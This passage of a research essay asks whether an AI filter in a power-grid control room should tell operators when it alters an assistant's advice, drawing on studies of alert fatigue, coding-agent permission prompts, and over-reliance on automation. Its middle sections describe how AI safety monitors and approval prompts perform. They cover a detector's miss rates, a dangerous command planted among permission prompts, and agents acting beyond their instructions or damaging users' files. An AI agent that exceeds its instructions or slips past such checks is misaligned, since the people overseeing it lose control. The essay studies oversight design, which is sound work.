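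The operator may find spoiled advice harder to judge than advice the filter left alone, because it comes from software that has run a simulation she can't run in her head. If her checks catch a quarter of the errors in altered advice and three-quarters of those in unaltered advice, the break-even point rises from 0.4 to 0.6.

The operator may also reject a good correction. If she follows up 80 per cent of the notices, she checks 6.4 of the eight good corrections in the example. If the notices include the original advice and she wrongly goes back to it in a quarter of those cases, she reintroduces 1.6 errors. That reduces the errors she catches from 3.4 to a net 1.8, no better than with no notices, assuming she makes no such mistakes when she never sees the original.

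A failed check can do more harm than a skipped one. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates reviews in the US food-aid programme, in which AI flags suspect cases and staff also carry out ordinary reviews. Flagged cases get no ordinary review afterwards, so nobody has a second chance to find an error that the first reviewer failed to correct. Failed corrections therefore harm the combined system's performance more than missing flags do. An operator who has read a notice and accepted the change is similarly unlikely to check it again.

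### Harm, learning and measurement

The calculation treats every unwarranted alteration as turning right advice into wrong advice, which exaggerates *F*. The Greek grid system's standard summary may be less useful than the answer it replaces, but it isn't wrong. If two of the four unwarranted alterations in the example were harmless, the break-even point would be 0.5.

The calculation also treats every error as equally harmful. A cautious filter may spoil advice by replacing a cheap manoeuvre with an expensive one, while an error it misses could overload a line. If a missed error does five times as much harm as a spoiled recommendation, notices are worth having only when the operator checks more than 80 per cent of them.

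The calculation ignores learning over time, and so omits much of the case that Norman and Billings made. A count of the errors caught in one shift can't show whether months of notices have taught an operator the assistant's weak points or taught her to dismiss the notices.

A grid company could replace some of the invented numbers with its own. Engineers can find *F* by re-examining all 12 alterations after a shift. *M* is much harder to measure, because missed errors are rare and nothing marks them. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of unaltered recommendations were wrong, the engineers would have to check about 300 of them and find every one correct, by the formula Lijo uses for audits.

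## Whether operators go on reading frequent notices

In the one-shift example, notices helped only if the operator followed up more than 40 per cent of them. Nobody seems to have measured that share for notices about altered advice, but doctors and programmers also get frequent messages from software. Doctors have seen drug warnings on their prescribing screens for decades, and programmers now use AI tools that need permission before they act.

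### Drug-safety alerts

When a doctor orders two drugs that interact badly, the prescribing software shows an alert. The doctor can then change the order or override the alert. A 2006 review, cited by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, found override rates of 49 to 96 per cent. Newer reviews of interaction alerts give similar figures. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) pooled 16 studies and found a rate of 90 per cent. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and found a rate of 79.8 per cent.

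Doctors who override most alerts may still be reading them. A doctor can read an alert carefully and reject it, perhaps because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that intensive-care doctors override about 90 per cent of interaction alerts, and that 84 per cent of these overrides seem appropriate because the alerts concern minor risks. Out of 100 alerts, doctors would therefore accept 10, rightly override about 76 and wrongly override about 14. If all 10 accepted alerts were worth accepting, doctors responded to about 40 per cent of the alerts that mattered, which is poor but much higher than the 10 per cent they accepted overall.

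Other hospitals may be very different. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the rate of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2 per cent in one study to over 90 per cent in another. The reasons doctors record for overriding don't help much either, because a doctor could choose "Will monitor", one of the most common, after careful thought or just to close the box.

In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) looked for a better measure of alert fatigue in 22 systematic reviews. Only one review defined it measurably, as the number of alerts. Three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They argue that if fatigue caused overrides, doctors should override every type of alert at a similar rate, important or not. In one study they discuss, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest override rate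 overall, which looks more like doctors misjudging one type of alert than general fatigue.

One proposal is to measure fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline. A grid company could measure fatigue with notices this way, but only if it started recording operators' responses in the first weeks.

### Repetition and workload

Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people get more alerts than they have time to sort, many of them uninformative. The other is desensitisation, in which an alert loses its effect the more often someone sees it. A hospital that blames overload should remove uninformative alerts, while one that blames desensitisation might redesign old alerts to look new.

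The data came from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York, between January 2010 and June 2013. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. The typical clinician accepted 19 per cent of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

Each extra reminder clinicians received per visit was associated with a 30 per cent drop in the likelihood that they would accept any given one. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, so these clinicians were not simply too busy.

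If each extra reminder cut the response rate by 30 per cent, however many there were, three reminders per visit would get about 1.5 times as many responses in total as one. Beyond three the total would fall, and six reminders would get no more responses than one. A comparison between clinicians is weak evidence for this estimate, because those who get more reminders also tend to have sicker patients and may have better reasons to put a reminder off. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for patients' illnesses but couldn't judge which overrides were right. They also found that clinicians who received more *drug alerts* per visit accepted more reminders, which a simple overload theory wouldn't predict.

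They found little sign of desensitisation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one showed an early peak followed by a fall, and it concerned flu vaccination, which patients had probably received elsewhere as the season went on. Six is a small number, though, and a randomised study by Embi and Leonard (2012) found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks.

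Prescribers go on heeding some alerts for years. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings that a patient's genes affect how the body handles certain common painkillers. Prescribers accepted 60 to 66 per cent of these alerts in every year from 2020 to 2024, with no downward trend. The alerts were rare, at 2,361 in five years, and tied to the individual patient. The overrides also seem deliberate, since prescribers overrode 60 per cent of the alerts for patients who had been prescribed such a painkiller before, but only about 4 per cent of the rest.

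### When hospitals cut alerts

If useless alerts lead people to overlook useful ones, removing them should help. Ancker and colleagues report that pharmacists' override rate at one children's hospital fell from 93 to 86 per cent after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The share of alerts that pharmacists accepted doubled, but it could have doubled without any change in their behaviour. If pharmacists accept 70 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital removes 500 that nobody ever accepted, they still accept 70 of the remaining 500, and the override rate falls to 86 per cent.

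A trial that measured what patients received is therefore more informative. *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) tested software that showed alerts only for high-risk drug combinations. Nine Dutch intensive-care units switched to the software in random order, and the trial included 9,887 patients. After adjustment, patients received 12 per cent fewer high-risk combinations. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* adds that intensive-care stays became shorter and that staff properly monitored more of the remaining high-risk combinations.

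This is the best evidence that fewer, better alerts work, but only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. In the other four, the trial tested the effect of introducing a few good alerts where there had been none. Its main measure also couldn't detect harm from the lower-risk combinations that no longer triggered an alert.

It is unclear how much harm overriding alerts causes. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies, with 43,413 patients, that compared care with and without interaction alerts. The alerts changed prescribing modestly. They did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large benefit or some harm.

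### How rare faults produce false alarms

An accurate detector raises mostly false alarms if the fault it looks for is rare, as with the mammogram in the breast-cancer example. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a detector that checks what the company's coding assistant is about to do. In tests, it blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and let through 17 per cent of dangerous ones, though the second figure comes from only 52 cases.

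Let *p* be the share of actions that are dangerous, *f* the share of harmless actions that the detector flags and *m* the share of dangerous actions that it misses. The share of alarms that are real is then

*p*(1 − *m*) / [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*].

The table applies Anthropic's error rates to 10,000 actions, with invented numbers of dangerous ones.

| Dangerous actions in 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
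|---|---|---|---|
| **Real alarms** | 83 | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| **False alarms** | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| **Share of alarms that are real** | 68% | 17% | 2% |

The detector is equally good in all three columns. With ten dangerous actions in 10,000, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about a fifth of the present level before half its alarms were real.

Anthropic's detector works in two stages. The first stage alone flags 8.5 per cent of harmless actions and misses 6.6 per cent of dangerous ones. In the middle column, it would raise about 850 false alarms. The slower second stage removes all but 40 of these but lets roughly one more dangerous action through.

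Hospital monitors can sound many alarms for each one that calls for action. Bonafide, Localio and Holmes (2017), in *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*, filmed nurses at a children's hospital. According to a news summary, Becker's Hospital Review's *Study*, 551 hours of video included 11,745 alarms, of which 50, or about one in 235, called for action. The nurses' adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. Given those odds, finishing another task first may be reasonable, but a nurse can't tell from the sound whether an alarm calls for action.

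For an overseer, the arithmetic partly reverses, because the rare event is the overseer's own mistake. A notice is useful as a warning when the altered advice is wrong, which happens less often the better the overseer is. If the grid company's filter had the error rates of Anthropic's detector, and replaced every recommendation it flagged with a good one unless the original was already right, it would make about eight good corrections in a shift and spoil about one recommendation. The operator would read roughly eleven notices of good corrections for each notice of a bad one.

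### Compliance and reliance

Psychologists who study alarms in the laboratory distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which in their narrower sense of the word is relaxing when the alarm is silent. An operator is complying if she investigates every notice, and relying if she stops checking recommendations that carry no notice. In the calculation for one shift, compliance corresponds to *r*, and reliance to the drop from *u* to *v*.

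The simplest theory is that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. People stop responding to alarms when they keep finding nothing wrong, and they start checking for themselves when they discover a fault the alarm missed. In 2006, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley examined how each kind of error affects compliance and reliance. Ancker and colleagues cite their work as evidence that false alarms can also worsen people's performance on the rest of the task, because sorting real alarms from false ones takes attention.

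People may also match their response rate to the proportion of alarms that are right. An operator who did this with the notices in the original example, a third of which marked wrong advice, would follow up a third of them and fall short of the 40 per cent she needed. With the more accurate filter, she would follow up about one in twelve. Manzey and colleagues' students, however, checked more of their alarms than matching would predict, perhaps because a check took only seconds. An operator who had to run a ten-minute simulation to check each notice would probably be more selective.

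### Approval prompts in AI coding tools

Programmers now face a similar problem. AI coding agents edit files and run commands, and many ask permission first. In its account of building the detector, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and called the result "approval fatigue". By August 2026 the figure was 97 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

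A high approval rate, like a high override rate, doesn't prove that users have stopped reading, since most of the requests were probably safe. The same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully, or Claude may get plans wrong more often.

Anthropic's experiment is less open to other explanations. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. About 17 per cent of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had already seen 50 or more prompts.

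The fall from 17 to 5 per cent is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. Fatigue can't easily explain why 83 per cent missed the command near the start. Some of those misses may be because the testers were working in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake. The prompts may explain more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and 31 involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

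Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of the 290 reports, including some of those 31. Anthropic's figures suggest this is common, since 62 per cent of users had at some point turned off the prompts or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. A prompt does more harm if it leads people to turn off all prompts than if they just ignore it.

Anthropic released its replacement, auto mode, as a preview in March 2026, according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), and made it the default for new sessions on several plans from 14 August. The detector reviews actions in place of the user. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer route or asks the user directly. The software goes back to asking for approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. This is close to telling people only when they must act, combined with an alarm on the rate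 of interventions. Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Anthropic, which sells the product and ran the comparison, still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Independent researchers found similar habits when they surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 64 per cent said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the AI's code, the figure was 61 per cent. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help, since 70 per cent of those who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices often approved without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of code changes were more careful about several types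 of action, perhaps because a comparison gives them something definite to look at. An overseer's notice could include a similar comparison.

In one experiment, giving people fewer prompts showed no sign of making them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its instructions. People who had to approve all 18 blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven. In a second group, a model handled eight harmless actions and asked people only about the other ten, including all seven bad ones. This group blocked 53.9 per cent, even though a larger share of its prompts mattered. The difference could easily be due to chance. The study took participants about eleven minutes, which is too short for them to have become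 tired of prompts, so it doesn't show what would happen over months.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since the user may have been tired or short of time. A grid company could make the same mistake by taking months of dismissed notices as proof that its operators didn't want them.

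### From alerts and prompts to notices

A doctor who overrides a drug alert is standing by her own order, which she wrote after thinking about the patient. The grid operator didn't write the recommendation that the filter rejected, so she has less reason to defend it. The high override rates for drug alerts therefore probably overstate how readily an operator would dismiss a notice.

An operator would also find a notice easier to skip than an interrupting alert. A doctor usually has to do something about an alert, even if she only clicks it away, while a line of text under a recommendation requires no action. People tend to respond less to messages that require less of them. In *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, reminders stopped about 1 per cent of the prescriptions they concerned, compared with 54 per cent for warnings.

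However, skipping a notice usually does less damage than skipping a drug alert. A dangerous order goes ahead if the doctor ignores a correct alert, whereas a good correction stays in place even if the operator ignores the notice about it. Eight of the twelve notices in the original example were about good corrections, so only skipping the other four, which were about spoiled advice, did her any harm that shift.

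Norman and Billings wanted people to learn from a machine's corrections, which requires remembering them. Ancker and colleagues describe a randomised trial of public-health messages in which each additional message per week reduced the odds that recipients would recall a message's content by 41 per cent. These messages gave information rather than challenging a decision, so they resemble notices more closely than drug alerts do. An operator who read every notice but remembered few of them would learn little over time about the assistant's weak points.

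Operators may stop reading notices even when the notices are accurate. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* found that most of the alerts it examined were correct but that many were irrelevant to the patient. A notice is nearly always correct, because the overseer did change something, but it can still be useless to the operator. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for some other purpose. A notice beside a recommendation is better timed, because it appears while the operator is deciding whether to follow the recommendation.

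Twelve notices a shift would come to about 2,400 over 200 shifts, roughly half the number of reminders and drug alerts that a clinician in New York received in a year. That seems manageable if the notices differ from one another. But repetition was associated with falling acceptance in Ancker and colleagues' data, so if 2,000 of the notices report the same mistake about the coastal line, the company would do better to repair the assistant.

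The company could also test its operators much as Anthropic's vendor tested programmers. It could put a bad alteration, with its notice, into a training simulation during each operator's first week and another after six months, then count how many operators catch each one.

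## Whether notices make operators rely too much on the overseer

Notices may also change how operators treat advice without a notice. Each notice reminds the grid operator that the overseer is checking the assistant's work. She may conclude that every unmarked recommendation is right and stop checking them herself, which would lower *v*, the share of them she checks.

Her conclusion would be only partly true, because the filter tests every recommendation but missed two errors in the one-shift example. Unmarked advice is still more reliable than altered advice, so she relies too much on the filter only if she relaxes her scrutiny of unmarked advice more than that difference justifies.

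### False headlines without a warning

After the 2016 US election, Facebook began attaching warnings to false news stories that fact-checkers had disputed. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, asked how these warnings affected belief in false stories that fact-checkers hadn't reached, since readers might take the lack of a warning as a sign that a story was true.

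In the first study, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw a "disputed" warning on six of the 12 false headlines, and the other group saw no warnings. On a scale from 0 to 1, false headlines received an average rating of 0.220 in the group that saw no warnings. In the group that saw warnings, the average was 0.187 for false headlines with a warning and 0.229 for those without one. The increase for headlines without a warning was statistically significant but small, about a quarter the size of the decrease that the warnings caused.

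The second study asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing, and used a more obvious warning, the word "FALSE" stamped in red. One group saw this stamp on 12 of 16 false headlines. Another group saw those stamps and a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of 16 true headlines.

| | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Would share a false headline with a stamp** | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
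| **Would share a false headline without a stamp** | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| **Thought unstamped headlines had been verified** | – | 38.3% | 16.0% |

When only false headlines carried stamps, people were more willing to share false headlines without a stamp. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect, because it made clear that nobody had checked the unstamped headlines. The instructions for the "FALSE"-only group stated that some unstamped headlines were unchecked, but more than a third of the group still believed otherwise. Explaining an overseer's limits once, in training, may therefore not be enough.

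Some of the extra belief was reasonable. Pennycook and colleagues showed with Bayes' rule that even a perfectly rational reader should believe unmarked headlines more. Let *p* be the share of headlines that are true and *c* the share of false ones that the fact-checkers mark, and suppose they never mark a true one. The share of unmarked headlines that are true is then

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)],

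which is larger than *p* whenever the fact-checkers catch anything. In the second study *p* was 0.5 and *c* was 0.75, so 80 per cent of the unstamped headlines were true. For the grid assistant, with *p* at 0.95 and *c* at 0.8, the figure is 99 per cent. The trouble is that a reader who can't tell the remaining false headlines from the true ones gives them the same extra credit.

Research on labels for AI-generated content has had mixed results. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) summarises an experiment in which labels on AI-generated images made people more receptive to false claims paired with human-made images. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), which also found side effects from labelling images, offers the implied truth effect as a possible explanation. But it notes that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they labelled headlines. These labels show who made something,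 not whether it is true, so neither result is a direct replication.

The trade-off is less favourable for an overseer's notices than for warnings on headlines. In the second study, a stamp reduced willingness to share a false headline by 13.7 percentage points, and the lack of a stamp increased it by 6.4. Stamps would therefore reduce the sharing of false headlines overall if fact-checkers caught more than about a third of them. The grid filter catches 80 per cent of errors, but it removes them before the operator reads the notices. Notices can therefore help her only where the filter made the advice worse, and any implied truth effect makes her more likely to accept errors that it missed.

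The remedy may not carry over either. "TRUE" stamps worked by separating checked headlines from unchecked ones, but the filter checks everything. A "checked" mark on each unaltered recommendation would give the operator no new information and might encourage her to rely on it, since "TRUE" stamps raised willingness to share true headlines from 40.9 to 46.0 per cent. A mark would probably be more useful on advice that the filter couldn't test properly, such as a plan involving a line missing from its simulation.

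### Cancers without a mark

Detection software for breast screening marks areas of a mammogram that may contain cancer. A reader who sees no marks may decide there is nothing to find. Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied this in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*. They used 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, that they had chosen because the software did badly on them. The software marked the right place in 10 of the cancers, only the wrong place in 11, and nothing in the other nine.

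Twenty film readers saw the software's marks when they judged the cases. They missed so many cancers that the researchers gave the same cases, without the marks, to 19 other readers. The table shows how often each group recalled women with cancer for further tests.

| What the software marked | Readers with the marks | Readers without the marks |
|---|---|---|
| **The right place** | 81% | 90% |
| **Only the wrong place** | 53% | 66% |
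| **Nothing** | 21% | 46% |

The gap in the top row could be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on a mammogram. Without those six, the figures for unmarked cancers are 33 and 54 per cent. The researchers did not assign readers to the two groups at random, so some of the gap may reflect differences in the readers' skill.

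The first group had reason to trust the software. All 20 had used it in an earlier trial, in which each set of 60 cases included only one or two cancers with no marks. Nobody told them that the new set had nine such cancers. Of the ten who answered a questionnaire afterwards, five said the marks had been more useful this time because fewer of them were distracting. A grid operator could make the same mistake if the filter's simulation went out of date. She would see fewer notices and might conclude that the assistant had improved.

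Alberdi and colleagues suggest that readers may have searched unmarked mammograms less thoroughly. Readers may also have noticed something doubtful and taken the lack of a mark as reassurance. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* provides some support for the second explanation. In its experiment, a mark in the wrong place made people more likely to mistake a cancer for a harmless mass. The paper's title indicates that people find more cancers when researchers stress that the software is fallible, so honest training about the filter might also help operators.

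Current AI can reassure people in the same way. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a study in which three radiologists shared the reading of 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. Six weeks later they read the mammograms again with marks and scores from a commercial AI system. They recalled 81 per cent of the cancers without the AI and 75 per cent with it. With the AI, they missed 39 cancers they had found before and found 16 they had missed.

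They also correctly cleared 71 more healthy women, raising that share from 67 to 86 per cent. With the AI, they changed a reading from suspicious to clear 168 times, 57 of them wrongly, and from clear to suspicious only six times. In ordinary screening, where very few women have cancer, the reduction in false alarms would matter much more than it did here. The radiologists always read without the AI first, so practice may also have affected the results.

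Both experiments compared having a checker with having none. A grid operator has a checker even under silent correction, and if she knows about it from training, she may relax without ever reading a notice. The mammography studies give good reason to expect people to rely on a checker, but they can't show that notices make them rely on it more.

### Sharing the work with a second checker

People often put less effort into a task they share than into one they do alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* describes experiments in which people monitoring the automation of a simulated chemical plant each cross-checked fewer of its decisions when they worked in pairs. In one experiment, the two partners together did not check significantly more decisions than one person working alone. If one person alone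 checks 30 per cent of decisions, two people checking independently need to check only about 16 per cent each to cover the same share. In two aviation studies, pairs also detected no more autopilot failures than individuals.

The operator could start loafing in this way as soon as they learn that the filter exists, whether or not it sends notices. This would probably do less damage than loafing between two people, because the filter doesn't become less thorough when the operator does.

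*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested something closer to a notice. Four radiologists reviewed the mammograms of 220 women after a first reader had marked them. The researchers randomised whether the first reader was an AI system or another radiologist, and whether they told the second reader which it was. Second readers corrected a first reader's error in 19.1 per cent of cases when they knew which it was and in 13.6 per cent when they didn't. They were also about twice as likely to overturn a wrong reading if it came from the AI rather than a radiologist.

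Telling people where a judgement came from therefore made them examine it more critically, which favours notices for the marked advice. The effect on unmarked advice is less clear. Each radiologist saw labelled and unlabelled cases in the same list, so part of the gap may be because they read the unlabelled ones less critically.

The same experiment shows how hard it can be to catch what a first checker has missed. The first reader overlooked a cancer in 52 readings, and the second reader also overlooked it in 32 of them. When the first reader had marked the cancer, the second reader dismissed it in only 13 of 316 readings. Some of the overlooked cancers were probably very hard to see, and the second reader may have searched less carefully for others because they were not marked.

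If errors that get past the grid filter are just as hard to spot, the operator loses less by checking less often. In the one-shift example, reducing her checks of unmarked advice from 30 to 10 per cent meant catching 0.4 fewer of the errors the filter missed. If she spotted only 38 per cent of the errors in the advice she checked, as the second readers did with theirs, the loss would be about 0.15. She might do better than the radiologists, though, because they were looking at the same images as the first reader, while she may know things that are not in the simulation.

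### Citations that few people check

Visible signs of checking can raise trust even when they are worthless. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions and rate their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw answers with no citations, and others saw one or five per answer. Among those who saw citations, some got links relevant to the answer and the rest got links taken from other people's questions.

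Citations raised trust significantly, even when they were random, although relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants could check a citation by moving the mouse over its number to see the web address, but they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations. Among the answers they checked, those with random citations had an average trust score of 7.55, about the same as the 7.73 for answers with no citations. Random citations therefore seem to have raised trust mainly when participants didn't check them.

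A notice that reads "altered for safety" could have a similar effect. It tells operators that something is checking the assistant, and most won't investigate how well. If they saw dozens of notices about harmless wording fixes, they might think the filter was thorough even if it missed every overload. However, the citations that Ding and colleagues studied raised trust in the answers they were attached to. Notices would cause over-reliance on the filter only if trust spread from the altered advice to the unaltered advice, which the study did not test.

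### An AI that visibly corrects a human

An experiment in which people watched an AI make corrections suggests the opposite. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 157 people to play students choosing courses with a human adviser in a simulated chat. In some versions, the adviser failed to notice that a course was not allowed. An AI assistant caught the mistake automatically, the adviser asked the AI to check, or the adviser worked alone and found it in a rule book. Every student ended up with a valid schedule.

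Participants who saw the AI catch a mistake rated it no more trustworthy than participants whose AI had nothing to correct, although the researchers had expected the AI's visible work to earn it some trust. The adviser lost trust after a mistake. Advisers who worked alone scored 84.6 out of 100 if they made no mistake and 63.9 if they did, while those who called on the AI scored 83.3 and 67.3. Participants also rated the adviser and AI as a team lower on two of three questions when there had been a mistake, even though the final advice was always right.

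If grid operators reacted this way, notices would make them warier of the assistant without making them more confident in the filter, which is roughly the effect Norman wanted from feedback. But operators could become too wary and reject good advice, since the participants' trust in the team fell even though its results were perfect.

But the AI in this experiment corrected a person. Kim and colleagues think participants held the adviser responsible because the adviser was the one they dealt with. A grid operator deals with two pieces of software on one screen and may not distinguish them as sharply. The AI was also right every time it stepped in, and each participant completed only one session of about 17 minutes. Only 109 participants saw a version with an AI, so the experiment could have missed a small rise in trust. It also measured participants' attitudes, not whether they checked for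 mistakes, and they could have stopped checking without giving the AI a higher score.

### Over-reliance under silent correction

Withholding notices can also lead to over-reliance, because the assistant then rarely seems to err. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term *calibration debt* for a growing gap between how much people rely on an AI system and how much they should. They argue that smooth everyday use increases reliance too quickly, and that serious failures may be too rare to correct it. Their perspective article presents no new data, but Do and Geyer's participants trusted a system more when its errors were hidden.

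*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that further supports this. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists the figures were 79.7 and 19.8 per cent. Every group saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much they affected the results. But it does show that long experience only partly protects people from following wrong suggestions, which matters for control rooms with skilled staff.

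Operators who read notices know that the assistant makes mistakes, but they may trust the filter too much. Operators who never see a notice may rely more on the assistant because they credit it with the filter's work.

None of these experiments compares the two effects. Researchers could compare them by telling two groups about the filter, sending notices to only one, and counting how often each group checks unaltered recommendations.

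A grid company could run a simpler version by counting those checks before and after it introduces notices. In the one-shift example, a fall from 30 to 10 per cent would cut checks of unmarked advice from 56 per shift to about 19, which would be obvious within days. If the company counted only how many of the overseer's missed errors its operators caught, it might need months to detect a change, because those errors are so rare.

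## Whether operators can tell a good alteration from a bad one

Under the last of the four policies, the overseer leaves the assistant's recommendation unchanged and puts its objection beside it, and the operator chooses. In the control room, she would read the plan to take the neighbouring line out of service, the filter's warning that the coastal line would overload, and the alternative of reducing the power station's output.

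There are good reasons to tell operators when the filter has altered a plan. In the one-shift example, a third of the filter's alterations were wrong, and the operator was the only remaining check. If she can see the original plan, she can restore it when she has information the filter lacks.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) goes further and would often drop the recommendation altogether. He imagines two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are planning and gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you suggest. When Miller polled an audience of more than 100 people, only three preferred Bluster. He argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, while good decision makers look for evidence for and against several. A tool like Prudence would let the operator propose her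 own remedies for the northern line and show her the evidence on each.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea. People who received evidence for and against a hypothesis made more accurate decisions and relied on the system less than people who received a recommendation, though under-reliance rose slightly.

Miller recommends this approach for fairly high-stakes decisions that come up rarely and leave time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) names critical infrastructure as one of the fields where the approach fits. An operator who reads 200 recommendations a shift makes high-stakes decisions but doesn't have time to explore each one. The filter alters only 12 of them, though, so she could use the approach for just those.

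Both Miller's proposal and the simpler one of showing two versions assume that she can judge which option is better.

### How well the operator has to choose

Of the filter's 12 alterations in the example, eight were good and four were bad. If the operator always follows the filter, she takes the right action eight times. If she sees both versions, she gains by rejecting a bad alteration and loses by rejecting a good one.

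Let *g* be the share of good alterations she rejects and *h* the share of bad ones. She ends up with 8(1 − *g*) + 4*h* right actions. Because there are twice as many good alterations as bad ones, this is more than eight only if she rejects bad ones at more than twice the rate of good ones (*h* > 2*g*). If she rejects half the bad ones and a tenth of the good ones, she gets 9.2 right. If she rejects half of each, she gets six.

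Scepticism alone therefore doesn't help, because it raises *g* as well as *h*. An experiment that changes how often people follow AI advice may show nothing about whether they can tell right advice from wrong.

### Two answers on one screen

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people a language model's two most likely answers to a question, each with a short explanation. They used the questions the model was least confident about, taken from tests of knowledge, reading and spotting deception. People got 28.4 per cent right on their own and 38.3 per cent with the two answers. The model alone got 37.7 per cent.

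About two-thirds of the improvement came from questions that the model had answered correctly, where participants' accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points. Where the model was wrong, their accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Participants also tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

The participants were lay people, and some of the questions were graduate-level science, so a trained operator would probably choose better in her own field. A model's second guess is also less informative than an objection, because it doesn't identify a fault in the first guess. But the order effect is a practical problem for a grid company. If the company lists the filter's version first, operators may keep most of the good corrections and most of the bad ones.

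Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) provide a closer analogy in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people with experience of buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. An AI system gave advice that was right 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw only its overall advice. Others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, or written explanations, or both.

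| Display | Overrode right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall advice only** | 32% | 44% | 61.8% |
| **With separate assessments** | 28% | 36% | 63.1% |
| **With an explanation** | 28% | 40% | 63.9% |
| **With both** | 23% | 35% | 66.9% |

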